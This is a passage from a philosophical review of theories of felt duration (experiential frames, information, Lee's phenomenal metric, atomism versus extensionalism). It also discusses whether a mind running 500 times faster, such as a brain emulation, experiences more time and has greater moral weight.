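One difficulty for the theory is that we don't seem to notice any frames. James wrote that consciousness "does not appear to itself chopped up in bits." Merino-Rajme suggests that people form a rough impression of how many frames an event contains. Mogensen thinks the theory doesn't need this, because an event could feel longer to a mind that has more frames while it lasts, whether or not the mind counts them.

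The theory explains every longer duration in terms of single frames, so one can also ask how long a single frame feels. Mogensen answers that the frame is the unit. He compares it to the standard metre bar, which once defined the metre and so was one metre long by definition. This answer works within one mind, but it is less clear that it works between two, because we can't lay two minds' frames side by side as we can two metal bars.

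If people are unaware of their frames, it is also unclear how a change in frame rate could make time seem to slow down. Mogensen suggests they would notice a change in what they could see. Someone whose frames sped up might see an assassin fly adjust its course in flight, a movement that is normally a blur. Someone whose frames slowed down might see a plant grow. This could explain why time would feel unusual when perception changes, but not why it seems to slow down during accidents, if fear leaves the sharpness of vision as it was.

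### The evidence for frames

Mogensen reviews several experiments that seem to show that experience comes in frames. The best known involves an illusion from old films, in which a turning wagon wheel appears to roll backwards. A film camera takes separate pictures. If the wheel turns 350 degrees between pictures, each one shows it 10 degrees behind the last, so it appears to turn slowly backwards. People can also see this illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in steady light. One explanation is that vision also takes separate pictures.

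Michael Herzog and colleagues (2020) described a more precise test. People watched a stream of vertical lines, some of which had an offset, a small sideways shift between their parts. Two opposite offsets within 450 milliseconds of each other cancelled out, so neither affected what people saw. In one version, there were three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. If the brain continuously averaged the previous 450 milliseconds of input, the second and third should have cancelled, because they were only 160 milliseconds apart. Instead, only the first and second cancelled. This suggests that the brain gathers about 450 milliseconds of input, settles what it has seen, and then starts again, so the third offset falls into the next window.

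The experiment also suggests that a window opens when the first offset appears, not on a fixed schedule. If windows ran on a schedule, two offsets 400 milliseconds apart would usually fall into different windows and wouldn't cancel. If windows do open this way, the number in a second depends on what the person is looking at as well as on how fast the brain works. A fast mind looking at a blank wall might not have many more windows than a person would.

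Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical brain activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. People are worse at perceiving fine differences in timing when their alpha rhythm is slower, perhaps because two flashes are then more likely to land in the same frame. Mioni and colleagues (2020) changed the rhythm by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. Participants learned how long a target stimulus lasted, then judged whether other stimuli lasted equally long. They judged stimuli to last longer when the rhythm was sped up and shorter when it was slowed down.

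This is the most relevant result for felt time, because participants' sense of duration changed when the experimenters altered the supposed frame rate. However, it concerns judged duration, and it could also be explained by the alpha rhythm pacing an internal clock and having nothing to do with frames of experience.

Estimates of how long a moment lasts also differ widely. *The emergence of subjective temporality* (Bellingrath, 2024) cites an old estimate from the Buddhist *Treasury of Abhidharma* of 65 moments in a finger snap.

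| Basis of the estimate | Length of one moment | Moments per second |
|---|---|---|
| *Treasury of Abhidharma* | about 15 ms | about 65 |
| Alpha rhythm | 83 to 125 ms | 8 to 12 |
| Von Baer | 100 to 167 ms | 6 to 10 |
| Line-offset experiment | about 450 ms | about 2 |

The largest number of moments per second is about thirty times the smallest. This doesn't affect the comparison between a person and an emulation whose brain processes all run 500 times faster, because the emulation has 500 times as many moments whichever kind turns out to matter. The choice does matter when comparing a person with a bird, because their alpha rhythms, flicker vision and longer windows might not differ by the same factor. Bellingrath's own theory ties the length of the present moment to how a mind models itself, so the length can vary within one person, for example during deep meditation.

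White (2018) reviewed the evidence that experience comes in frames and found it unpersuasive. Herzog's group suggests that consciousness switches off between frames. Mogensen doesn't think the evidence shows this, though he reads it as support for sudden changes in what people experience. Experience could instead work like a liquid crystal display, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it.

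### Felt time as information

Slow-motion film shows more detail per second than ordinary sight does, which makes it tempting to identify felt duration with how much information the mind takes in. Lee lists four things that "information" might mean here, and he isn't sure that all of them are well defined for every experience:

- how improbable the perceived scene was beforehand, which is the standard measure in the mathematical theory of information
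- how large the mind's representation of the scene is, for instance how many yes-or-no questions it would take to find out what someone was perceiving
- how fine the detail is, in space or in time
- how many noticeable events there are that the brain could use as cues to how much time has gone by.

Some psychologists have used ideas of this kind to explain the oddball effect, in which an unexpected red circle in a series of black ones seems to last longer than the others. Tse and colleagues suggested that the surprise attracts attention, so the brain picks up more cues to time. Eagleman and Pariyadath proposed in 2009 that subjective duration reflects the energy the brain uses to process a stimulus, which is lower for repeated items.

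Lee accepts that information may help the brain keep track of time, but he denies that felt duration consists of information. He argues that information is neither sufficient nor necessary for felt duration. A mind could have rich experience but no mechanism for timing it, and the richness wouldn't give it any sense of duration, just as the sand in an hourglass doesn't measure time unless someone reads the level. Another mind could have a sense of duration because it timed events with dedicated circuits that ignored the flow of information.

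He supports this with ordinary cases. Hearing resolves much shorter intervals than vision, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in what we hear than in what we see. Someone who takes off their glasses or closes their eyes loses a lot of visual detail, but time doesn't seem to speed up for them. Closing the eyes is particularly hard for the information theory to explain, because the amount of information falls sharply and suddenly, and sudden changes should be the easiest to notice. A mind that had only thoughts, mental images and pains could also have a sense of duration, and most measures of information don't apply to those.

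Accident reports don't settle the matter either. The Conversation's *Why accidents and emergencies seem to dramatically slow down time* suggests that people may take in more impressions in an emergency because time has already slowed for them. If so, the extra impressions result from slowed time and can't be what it consists of.

Lee makes the same objection to Phillips. A large amount of conscious thought doesn't by itself produce an experience of duration, he says, so something has to measure the thought and use it to keep time. Phillips could answer that, on his theory, people are aware of how long an event lasts *relative to* their thoughts, and that he never equated felt duration with the amount of thought. But that awareness presumably needs some mechanism too, and Phillips doesn't describe one in detail. Arstila's theory is less exposed to the objection because it includes a learned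 sense of how fast things normally go.

If Lee is right, nobody can work out how time feels to a fast mind from its speed alone. An emulation would inherit whatever timing mechanism the human brain has. A mind of another design might have a different one or none, and in that case thinking 500 times as much in a second wouldn't make that second feel longer.

### Three test minds

Three imaginary minds, each listening to a one-second tone, show where the theories disagree. In the first, every mental process runs 500 times faster than in a person. In the second, only thought is faster, and it sees and hears at the human rate. In the third, only the senses are faster, and it thinks at an ordinary pace. Each mind has always been like this, so none of them finds its own pace strange. The table compares how long the tone feels to each mind with how long it feels to a person. It follows Mogensen's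 proposal that a difference in felt duration is a difference in what is normal for each mind.

| Theory | Whole mind faster | Only thought faster | Only perception faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 500 times longer | 500 times longer | about the same |
| Available actions | 500 times longer if its body keeps up | little longer with an ordinary body | about the same |
| Count of frames | 500 times longer | about the same, unless thoughts have frames | 500 times longer |
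| Amount of information | longer on some measures | depends on whether thoughts count | longer on some measures |

The theories come closest to agreeing about the mind that is faster throughout, but even here the information theory is ambiguous. Because the tone is steady, each frame after the first few is almost completely predictable, so by the standard mathematical measure 5,000 frames contain hardly more information than ten. But if we measure information by adding up the sizes of all the mind's representations, 5,000 frames contain 500 times as much as ten.

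The agreement becomes more complete if the world speeds up along with the mind, as it could in a simulation. Phillips discusses the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of another Earth where everything happens twice as fast as here. Phillips argues that a man called Oscar and his double on the fast Earth would experience duration in the same way, because the relation between thought and events is the same for both. Peacocke used the case to argue the opposite, though David Chalmers has expressed sympathy with a view like Phillips's. If Phillips is right, a simulated second would feel like a second to a mind at a ratio of 500, even though it took two milliseconds on the clock. Counting frames gives the same answer, since a simulated second would contain the usual number of frames. Phillips adds, crediting Lee, that cases where someone speeds up gradually without losing consciousness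 need more careful thought.

The second mind, with fast thought and ordinary senses, is probably the most realistic, since a computer can easily run faster than a standard camera and microphone. It does more than eight minutes' worth of thinking during the tone, so on the speed-of-thought theory the tone feels very long to it. On a strictly perceptual version of frame theory, it has ten frames during the tone, as a person does, so the tone feels no longer to it than to a person. Merino-Rajme's theory covers conscious experience in general, so perhaps thoughts should have frames too. But the evidence for frames comes mainly from vision, and if thoughts have their own faster frames, the same second contains both ten frames and 5,000. The theory would need a rule for which count sets how long the second feels.

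Prosser's theory differs again, in that the same thinking would go with very different felt durations depending on what the mind was connected to. In the example of the falling cup, the cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, and a person needs about 0.2 seconds to react, which leaves 0.25 seconds to move. A mind that decided almost instantly but had to catch the cup with an arm no faster than ours would have nearly 0.45 seconds to move, less than twice as long as a person has. If its only actions were sending messages to other fast minds, it could do hundreds of times more in the interval than a person could.

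The third mind perceives 5,000 frames in a second but thinks only as much as a person does in that time. Frame theory implies that the tone feels 500 times longer to it than to a person, but on the speed-of-thought theory the tone feels the same length to both. Arstila would expect such a mind to feel that the world was rushing past if its senses had only just sped up, because it couldn't keep up with what it saw. Lee's point about hearing seems to count against frame theory. If sharper timing meant more frames, and more frames meant longer felt time, a sound should feel longer than a sight of the same length, because hearing has more precise timing. Frame theorists could reply that all the senses share one set of frames, and that hearing can resolve fine detail within a single frame. But then sharp senses are weak evidence of a high frame rate, which also weakens the argument from flicker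 vision in animals.

Lee's objection complicates all three cases. If the fast-thinking mind judged durations with a dedicated timer, and the engineers left that timer at human speed, the tone might seem to last exactly as long to it as it does to us, even though it thinks 500 times faster. How time felt to it would depend on a component that its builders could have designed differently.

Experiments on emulations could in principle distinguish between the theories, since researchers could speed up one part of the mind at a time and ask what changed. They would learn what makes time seem *unusually* slow to that mind. They would still need an argument, such as Mogensen's, to infer how time normally feels to a mind that has always been fast.

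### No common unit of thought

"500 times as much thought" has a clear meaning when the two minds think the same thoughts, as an emulation and the person it copies could. Its meaning is much less clear when the minds work in different ways. Mogensen points out that Phillips never explains what an *amount* of mental activity is, and that Lee and Prosser doubt that conscious thought has any natural unit.

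The obvious ways to measure how much thinking a mind does all have problems. Counting thoughts requires a way of telling where one ends and the next begins, and it isn't clear whether remembering a telephone number is one thought or ten. If we count steps of computation instead, a badly written program does more thinking than an efficient one that reaches the same conclusions. Measuring a thought by the time a person would need for it works only for thoughts that people can have, and it gives different answers for different tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies two seven-digit numbers thousands of times faster than a person can on paper, but it can't recognise a face.

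Mogensen argues that the more two minds differ, the less certain it is that a common measure exists. He compares this to asking whether more electric charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Each flow has its own unit, and nothing converts one into the other.

Frame theory seems to avoid this, because any two counts can be compared. But it has to assume that both minds have frames, and Mogensen sees nothing in the nature of consciousness that requires this. If a mind's experience is continuous, the number of its frames might be undefined, infinite, or just one, with that frame lasting until the mind loses consciousness. None of these gives a sensible felt duration. If there were only one frame, an hour-long concert would feel as long as a single note, provided that the mind stayed conscious throughout.

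A program that simulates a brain advances in time steps whose size the programmer chooses. If each step counted as a frame, halving the step would double the felt time of every experience, even if the simulated brain thought and perceived in the same way. So a frame would have to be something in the simulated brain itself, like the 450-millisecond window in the line-offset experiment. In an emulation, researchers could look for the same windows they had found in people. A mind of some other design might have no such window, and then the ratio of 500 would depend on the task chosen to measure it.

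## Whether an experience has a felt length of its own

People who count thoughts and people who count frames disagree about what felt duration is, but both assume that a stretch of experience has a felt length to measure. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee doubts this. He accepts that the same second could seem different to different minds, but denies that an hour of waiting has a felt length of its own. If he is right, there may be no answer to how long a wait felt to a fast mind until that mind looks back on it.

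### Quickly and Slowly

In a 2013 draft, Lee imagines two people called Quickly and Slowly. A ball that crosses a room in one second looks to Slowly the way a ball that takes two seconds looks to Quickly, and the same two-to-one relation holds for every duration and speed that both can perceive. The names describe how the world seems to each person, so Slowly has the faster mind. A mind at a ratio of 500 would be an extreme Slowly.

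Neither Quickly nor Slowly misperceives anything. Both could time a race correctly and agree with the clock on the wall. In an illusion of duration, something appears to last longer or shorter than it does. In the oddball effect, for example, people take the red circle to last longer than it does. Quickly and Slowly have no such illusion, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere.

Perhaps people perceive durations relative to something inside themselves, as they may see the sizes of objects relative to their own bodies. A one-second tone would then relate differently to the processes in Quickly's brain than to those in Slowly's, and each would perceive their own relation to it correctly. Lee discussed this idea in a 2017 chapter. Phillips writes in *The significance of temporal experience* that the chapter raises serious difficulties for simple accounts of this kind and leaves the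 puzzle unsolved.

### A built-in felt length

Another explanation is that experience has a length of its own, which can differ from its length on the clock. Lee calls this the phenomenal metric. ("Phenomenal" is the philosophers' word for what an experience is like for the person who has it.) He attributes the idea, or something close to it, to the philosopher Barry Dainton. The metric would have four features:

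- It is part of what the experience is like.
- It belongs to stretches of experience that go on for some time, not to single moments.
- It measures those stretches at least roughly, so that one can be twice as long as another.
- It has to do with how long the experience feels.

Clock time has the second and third features but lacks the first, because two stretches that are equal on the clock can feel very different. A count of frames also measures stretches of experience, but it isn't clear that a person can feel the number of frames.

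If the metric exists, it easily explains the case of Quickly and Slowly, because Slowly's experience of a one-second event has twice the felt length of Quickly's. Lee grants that this is the natural thing to say and that many ordinary judgments about pain and pleasure seem to depend on it. But he gives three arguments against it: that illusions of duration are local, that experience consists of atoms with no room for such a metric, and that measuring how dense experience is cannot recover the metric.

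### Illusions confined to one sense

If a single metric applied to all of experience, an illusion of duration should stretch everything a person perceives at the time. Pariyadath and Eagleman did not find this in their flicker test of the oddball effect, and Lee takes the result as evidence against such a metric.

Viera's *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* (2019) collects more evidence that the brain has many separate timing mechanisms. Things people see during a rapid eye movement seem briefer, but things they hear do not. Psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms, severely impairs the timing of intervals longer than about two seconds but seems not to affect shorter ones. Magnetic stimulation of part of the frontal cortex disturbs timing over seconds, whereas stimulation of the cerebellum disturbs timing over milliseconds. Viera searched the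 literature for a patient who had lost all sense of time at once and found none.

Someone who thinks experience has a felt length of its own could say that each sense has a separate one. But they would then have to say how many separately stretchable streams a person has, since even within vision, eye movements change apparent duration without changing apparent rhythm. Alternatively, they could say that the brain's timers go wrong individually while experience keeps a felt length that none of them measures. But this felt length would no longer be connected to how long things seem, which was the reason for believing in it.

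The argument from illusions makes a single metric less plausible in people, but it has little bearing on whether a mind that speeds up as a whole would undergo a global change. If an emulation runs 500 times faster, all its timing mechanisms do too, so seeing, hearing and thinking would change together whether or not there is a single metric.

### Two ways to hear a melody

Someone who hears the notes C, D and E, each half a second long, hears a rising phrase, not just three notes in succession. Philosophers disagree about how the experience of that phrase is laid out in time.

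Extensionalists hold that the experience is a process that lasts about a second and a half and consists of hearing C, then D, then E. On a strong version of the view, these parts match the notes in order and length.

Atomists hold that no such match is needed. By the time E sounds, the brain has produced a single experience that presents C, D and E as coming in that order. No earlier part of that experience is a hearing of C alone. It resembles a printed score, where all three notes are on the page together and their positions show their order.

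The brain takes time to produce any experience, so an atom of experience lasts for a while, and one atom may overlap the next. Atomism therefore doesn't imply that experience comes in separate frames. Atomism is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) calls the retentional model, in which an episode with little or no length of its own presents an extended stretch of time.

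The disagreement matters because a phenomenal metric requires stretches of experience that are themselves experiences, with parts that can be closer together or further apart in felt time. Extensionalism holds that such stretches exist, at least for the length of a few notes of music. On this view, a whole symphony is too long to be one experience, so its felt length would have to come from a chain of shorter, overlapping experiences.

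According to atomism, only the atoms of experience have a character of their own. One atom can present the note D as half a second long, and D may seem longer in Slowly's atoms than in Quickly's. But the ten minutes that contain the tune are just a succession of atoms. Each atom has its own short timeline, and no single timeline joins them, so the ten minutes have no felt length of their own. The brain can even present two events in one order in one atom and in the reverse order in the next.

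So atomism rules out the metric, while extensionalism allows it but doesn't require it. An extensionalist can hold that hearing the melody takes a second and a half by the clock and has no other length.

### The case of lightning and thunder

Lee defends atomism in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), arguing that extensionalism conflicts with how the brain represents time. Viera explains the argument using the example of a distant storm.

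Someone who sees a flash and then hears thunder can say that the thunder came second, so information about their order must reach the parts of the brain that control speech. But the brain's first response to the flash is over by the time the thunder arrives, and the flash can then influence speech only through a trace it has left. The brain must therefore combine this trace with its response to the thunder in one state that represents both events. Lee calls this trace integration. He assumes that what we experience is normally available for speech and reasoning, so the experience of the thunder following the flash must depend on the combined state. Since that state represents both events throughout the same interval, the experience does not have an earlier part for the flash and a later part for the thunder.

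Viera accepts that the brain has to combine traces but rejects Lee's conclusion. In his example of an 80-millisecond tone, the brain state that finally represents the tone's length is the end of a process whose earlier stages might represent 50, 60 or 70 milliseconds. If the experience is the whole process, it unfolds along with the tone, as extensionalists say, even though only the last stage affects speech. Lee's argument also depends on the claim that the experience is the result of the process, not the process itself, and facts about what speech can use don't establish that.

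Extensionalists, who hold that experience is itself spread out in time, also argue from introspection. We seem to hear C before we hear D, and Phillips has argued that experience is as it seems on careful reflection. Viera replies with the example of Susan, who has two instruments for monitoring a pair of events she can't see. One plays two tones in the same order as the events. The other uses the colour of one lamp to show which event came first and the shade of another to show the delay. Susan learns the same facts from either instrument, so what she knows doesn't reveal which one she is using. In the same way, knowing that D follows C in our experience doesn't tell us whether the experience itself is spread out in time.

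Viera concludes that neither extensionalism nor atomism works as a general account. He thinks extensionalism fits how the brain times short intervals within one sense, while atomism fits judgments of order between the senses, where people can come to see a flash as preceding the key press that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that such cases are a problem only for extensionalists who hold that experience must always match the order of events exactly. Lee's strongest argument against the metric depends on this unresolved dispute.

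### Rebuilding felt length from atoms

A defender of the metric could accept atomism and try to derive felt length from how densely the atoms are packed, or from how much information they carry. Lee replies, as he does to information theories of felt time, that such a quantity affects how long anything seems only if some mechanism uses it to keep time.

Lee adds an argument about films. Suppose Quickly watches a two-hour film while Slowly watches the same film at double speed, in one hour. (The draft swaps the two names, which doesn't fit its own definition.) Slowly's experience after half an hour could be exactly like Quickly's after an hour, and so on to the end. Experience passes at different rates for the two, yet each moment of one viewing is just like the matching moment of the other. So neither of them feels the rate at any moment, and Lee concludes that adding it up over the film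 could not produce a felt length.

### Pains that match moment by moment

Atomism has a strange consequence when an experience doesn't change. Suppose Quickly and Slowly each have five minutes of pain at the same constant intensity. At every moment Quickly's pain is just like Slowly's. If, as atomism holds, the character of a stretch of experience depends entirely on the character of its moments, the pains themselves are exactly alike. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes, and may feel at the end that more time has gone by, but those are other mental states, separate from the pain.

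The same reasoning applies to a single person. We can pair each moment of a five-minute pain with the moment three times as far into a fifteen-minute pain of the same intensity, so the moment at one minute goes with the moment at three minutes. Each pair matches perfectly, and no moment in either pain is left over. If clock length is not itself something the person feels, as Lee holds, then nothing in the two pains distinguishes them. Lee calls this result paradoxical but accepts it.

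Mogensen gives a cleaner version, which he credits to Lee's draft. A mind comes into existence, feels constant pain for one second and ceases to exist. It has only the few milliseconds of memory it needs to have a sense of the present. In a second case, the same thing happens over two seconds. Without longer memory, the mind can't look back and judge that the second pain lasted longer. Every moment of the first case still has an exact counterpart in the second, twice as long after the start. Mogensen finds it obvious that the two-second pain is worse, and uses the case in an argument about welfare.

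The pairing within one person works only if experience is continuous. If it came in ten separate frames a second, five minutes of pain would contain 3,000 frames and fifteen minutes 9,000, leaving 6,000 frames of the longer pain unpaired. Lee could answer that the person feels each frame but not how many there are. Still, if experience does come in frames, anyone who thinks their number matters has a way to resist the paradox.

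### Felt length in hindsight

Lee proposes what he calls the retrospective view, on which the nearest thing a long experience has to a felt length is how long it seems when the person looks back on it, either afterwards or while it is still going on. This impression has a character of its own, beyond any belief about the number of minutes, and the same five minutes could leave a longer impression on Slowly than on Quickly without either being wrong. On this view, the length belongs to the relation between the experience and a later act of looking back, so an experience has no felt length if the person never looks back on it.

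Lee himself points out problems with the view. Suppose someone about to undergo a painful procedure learns that a doctor will alter their memory immediately afterwards, so that the pain will seem to have been short. This is little comfort, because the person dreads the pain, not the memory of it. Mogensen describes a related case, in which someone is in pain for one minute while falsely remembering five earlier minutes of it. At the end, the person might be unable to tell this apart from six minutes of pain, but the one minute is clearly not as bad.

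A pain may also seem endless just after it stops and brief an hour later, or a person may be too disoriented to have any impression of its length. On this view, the pain would then have several felt lengths, or none. Lee once thought these consequences serious enough to reject the view, but he now accepts them. He argues that introspection doesn't contradict the view, because we only assume, and don't observe, a built-in difference between five minutes of pain and an hour of it.

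If the pain has no felt length to remember, it is also hard to say what the impression is of. Lee replies that the same difficulty arises for events outside the mind. Quickly and Slowly have different impressions of how long a tone lasted, and a tone has no felt length either. Perhaps both impressions are about how a duration relates to the pace of the brain's timekeeping processes. The 2017 chapter brings out difficulties with this kind of account, so the reply is weaker than it looked in the draft.

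Extensionalists can reject the paradox at its first step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Matthew Soteriou holds that a person's state at an instant depends on what is going on over an interval that includes that instant. If so, we can't build five minutes of pain out of its moments and then compare the moments one by one. The fifteen-minute pain is a longer process with more parts, and tampering with someone's memory of it doesn't change its length.

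This distinguishes five minutes from fifteen, because the processes differ in clock length, but not Quickly's five minutes from Slowly's, which have the same clock length. To distinguish those, extensionalists need to add the phenomenal metric and address the evidence that illusions of duration are local.

### Felt length at a ratio of 500

Suppose a person and a mind that runs 500 times faster both listen to a steady hum for one minute. The table compares what three positions imply about this case and about the two pairs of pains.

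| Case | Extensionalism with the metric | Extensionalism with clock length only | Atomism with the retrospective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of pain in Quickly and in Slowly | Slowly's is twice as long | the same length | the pains match, but Slowly's may seem longer in hindsight |
| Five and fifteen minutes of pain in one person | the second is three times as long | the second is three times as long | the pains match, but the second may seem longer in hindsight |
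| One minute of hum for a person and for the fast mind | 8 hours 20 minutes for the fast mind | one minute for both | depends on the impression each has in hindsight |

With the metric, the hum has a felt length of more than eight hours for the fast mind, even if the mind never thinks about it again. The felt length builds up as the mind listens, so erasing the memory afterwards would not remove it.

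On the retrospective view, copies of the mind could hear the hum in the same way while it lasted, yet the same minute could have very different felt lengths for them. An emulation that kept its human memory and timing mechanisms might look back on the minute as a whole working day. If engineers erased the minute from a second copy's memory before it could look back, that copy would have no impression of its length. A third copy, with a timer reset to match the wall clock, might look back on it as a single minute.

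In a simulation that runs at the mind's own pace, the melody's three notes take three milliseconds on the clock instead of a second and a half. Atomists can easily accept this, because on their view a brief state can present a longer phrase. It is harder to accept for an extensionalist who thinks that an experience must last as long as the phrase it presents, since the hearing takes only three milliseconds. The extensionalist could say that the phrase seems that short to the mind, but this is hard to believe if the mind otherwise hears it as a person would. It is more plausible to say that experience matches only the order and relative lengths of the notes, each of which takes a third of the phrase. This is close to Phillips's claim that we perceive only how long one thing lasts compared with another. But relative lengths alone don't give the phrase a length, so the extensionalist would still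 need the metric, or a comparison with the mind's own thoughts, to explain why the phrase feels like a second and a half.

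## Whether a faster mind lives through more in an hour

A pain is worse the longer it lasts. Suppose a person and a mind running 500 times faster are both in pain for one minute, and a doctor can help only one of them. If how bad a pain is depends on clock time, the two pains are equally bad. If it depends on felt duration, the fast mind may be going through about eight hours of pain, and the doctor should probably help it.

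### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) call the second answer the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. When the length of an experience matters in its own right, they write, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They state the principle without arguing for it, to illustrate the kind of ethical claim that fast minds would make relevant.

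They distinguish subjective duration from judged duration. They think a stimulant that makes thoughts race distorts the perception of time without changing its subjective rate, because the brain's basic computations probably still run at about their usual speed. Moving an emulation to a faster computer does change the rate, so subjective time in their sense is clock time multiplied by the speed ratio. Critics of the principle doubt that this number measures anything worth caring about.

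Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what should happen to an emulation that commits a crime and receives a four-year prison sentence. If it runs 500 times faster than a human, four years on the clock would be 2,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would be over in less than three days. Neither seems equivalent to the human sentence. Human prisoners lose their place in the outside world as their children grow up and their jobs go to others, and an emulation released after three days would have lost almost none of this. Prison also protects possible victims, who live at ordinary human speed. The principle that subjective duration is what counts morally applies only to what it is like to serve the sentence.

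The question matters more when fast minds compete with people for resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. If such a mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, they write, subjective time seems the correct measure of how much it gains from a longer life. They think this is one of several ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would require close to twice as much hardware, up to speeds well beyond ours. A rich digital mind could therefore buy extra subjective years more cheaply than any human could.

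The question also affects how we weigh human pleasure against pain. Mogensen cites studies in which people feel time pass slowly when they are in pain and quickly when they feel good. If felt duration counts, an hour of suffering is worse than an equally intense hour of happiness is good, because the suffering feels longer. This could explain why some philosophers hold that pain matters more than pleasure. *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a post on the blog Vacchablogga, concludes, more gloomily, that felt duration magnifies everything bad in life and shrinks everything good.

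### The argument from Simone's reruns

The same post calls people who measure pain by the clock objectivists and people who measure it by felt duration subjectivists. It defends subjectivism by arguing that the value of an experience in itself depends only on what it is like to have it. On this view, five minutes of pain while time passes at the ordinary rate feels exactly like ten minutes of the same pain while time seems to pass twice as fast, so the two pains are equally bad.

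Mogensen considers a more detailed version of this reasoning, in which tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, down to the molecules, from her birth until her death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her lifetime of neural activity several times at different speeds. Some runs finish within an hour and others take decades.

1. A detailed enough simulation of a brain has the same experiences as the brain.
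2. Changing the speed of the hardware changes how long a run takes, but the computations and the experiences stay the same.
3. So each of the simulated lives feels exactly like Simone's from the inside.
4. Lives that feel exactly alike from the inside are equally good or bad, as far as their experiences go.
5. So the reruns are all as good as Simone's own life in that respect, whatever their speed.
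6. The runs differ enormously in clock time but not in felt duration, so felt duration is probably what counts.

Mogensen accepts, for the sake of argument, that a simulation could be conscious and that equally good reruns would be evidence for felt duration. But he denies that anyone has given a good reason to think the reruns are equally good. The two available reasons seem to be that the lives feel the same from the inside and that they consist of the same computation.

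### Matching the moments of two lives

Whether someone could tell two lives apart from the inside depends on which moments of each we compare. If we match them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart. An hour after her birth, Simone is a newborn, but an hour into a rerun at 500 times her speed, the simulated Simone is nearly three weeks old. The lives feel alike only if we match moments at the same point in her subjective time. But that assumes subjective time is the right way to compare experiences, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Mogensen concedes that matching by the clock would beg the question in his own favour.

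A defender could avoid choosing a pairing by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way of pairing their moments so that the person could not tell the moments in each pair apart. Mogensen answers with the two uniform pains he adapts from Lee, one lasting one second and the other two seconds. Their moments can all be paired in this way, so the pains are indistinguishable by this definition, yet the longer one seems clearly worse. So experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

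In the comments on a post about his paper, one reader objects that the numbers from 0 to 1 can also be paired one-to-one with the numbers from 0 to 2, though nobody thinks the two ranges are the same. Mogensen replies that his definition also requires that the person be unable to tell the paired moments apart.

The example disproves the general rule that indistinguishable experiences have equal value, but it doesn't favour clock time. The same mind has both pains, so the longer one presumably also contains twice as much subjective time, and a subjectivist can agree that it is worse. The example also differs from Simone's reruns, which all go through the same steps of computation however long they take. A simulated mind in pain for two seconds would go through twice as many steps as it would in one second at the same speed.

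### What a list of steps leaves out

A defender can therefore make the argument from computational equivalence. If a mind is what a brain computes, and every rerun performs the same computation, then perhaps every rerun contains the same experiences in the same amount, however long it takes.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Its computation is a sequence of configurations, each of which leads to the next. The model doesn't specify how long the machine stays in each configuration or takes to reach the next, so the same computation could take a millisecond per step or a year per step.

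Mogensen replies that leaving out time is a well-known limitation of the model. Critics of the computational theory of mind, such as Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, argue that thinking happens in real time and that a model without time can't fully describe it. Defenders answer that one can add assumptions about how long each operation takes in a brain. Both sides accept that a full account of the mind has to include time. The model leaves it out, much as the written record of a chess game leaves out how long the players thought about each move, so its absence is no evidence that time makes no difference to experience.

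The argument can also be made without Turing machines. Imagine two brains that undergo the same physical events in the same order, but one runs twice as fast. Many people would say that the two have equally good experiences. If their reason is that the list of events is the same, Mogensen's reply still applies, because the list also leaves out time. But his reply only removes a reason for thinking that the two brains are equally well off. Someone who finds it obvious that they are can continue to believe it.

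If we measure suffering by the clock, running the worst hour of Simone's life at half speed would double her suffering, although nothing new would happen in her mind. Another reader of Mogensen's post points out that slowing a processor's clock usually leaves the signals travelling at the same speed and only lengthens the pauses between them. If nothing happens to Simone during the pauses, it is hard to see why longer ones would make her life worse, any more than spending longer unconscious would.

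### Whether faster thought makes a pain worse

Mogensen argues that no plausible theory of felt duration makes it worth caring about for its own sake. On one theory, which he calls cognitivism and attributes to Arstila and Phillips, a pain feels longer when more thoughts accompany it. He finds it obvious that the extra thoughts alone don't make the pain worse. If two people have equally intense pains for the same number of seconds, and one of them thinks faster about other things, he sees no reason to pity that person more.

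He notes that thinking faster could make a pain worse indirectly. Pain feels more intense to people who pay attention to it, expect it to increase or imagine the worst, and someone with racing thoughts might do more of all three. But the pain would then be worse because it was more intense, and he is asking whether felt duration matters when intensity stays the same.

One objection is that descriptions of what underlies a feeling often sound unimportant. A list of firing nerve cells doesn't sound terrible, yet pain is terrible, and some philosophers think pain is nothing more than such firing. Mogensen answers that this view of pain is controversial, since only about half of philosophers seem to accept it. Cognitivism also describes felt duration in terms that come from examining our own experience, so if felt duration matters, it should be easier to see why. We know what pain is like from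 having it, but he thinks we have only a vague idea of felt duration until we have a theory of what it is.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft based on a master's thesis in bioethics, responds to an earlier version of Mogensen's paper, from 2023. It suggests that people who imagine thinking faster picture their ideas racing while the rest of experience goes on as usual. A mind at a ratio of 500 would differ much more from us, because its perception and its awareness of pain would speed up too. The draft argues that if we could speed up a person's thoughts one at a time, we would eventually speed up the ones that make the surrounding world seem to slow down. Those thoughts set subjective time, and we might care how fast they run even if we don't care about the speed of someone's idle thoughts.

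### Frames with gaps between them

The other theory Mogensen considers is that felt duration is the number of experiential frames. He argues that a mind with continuous experience might have no frames to count, though eight hours of pain would surely be worse for it than one second. He therefore objects to the argument that a pain with more frames must contain more pain because it is made of frames. Anyone who thinks the number of frames matters has to explain why, and he considers two possible explanations.

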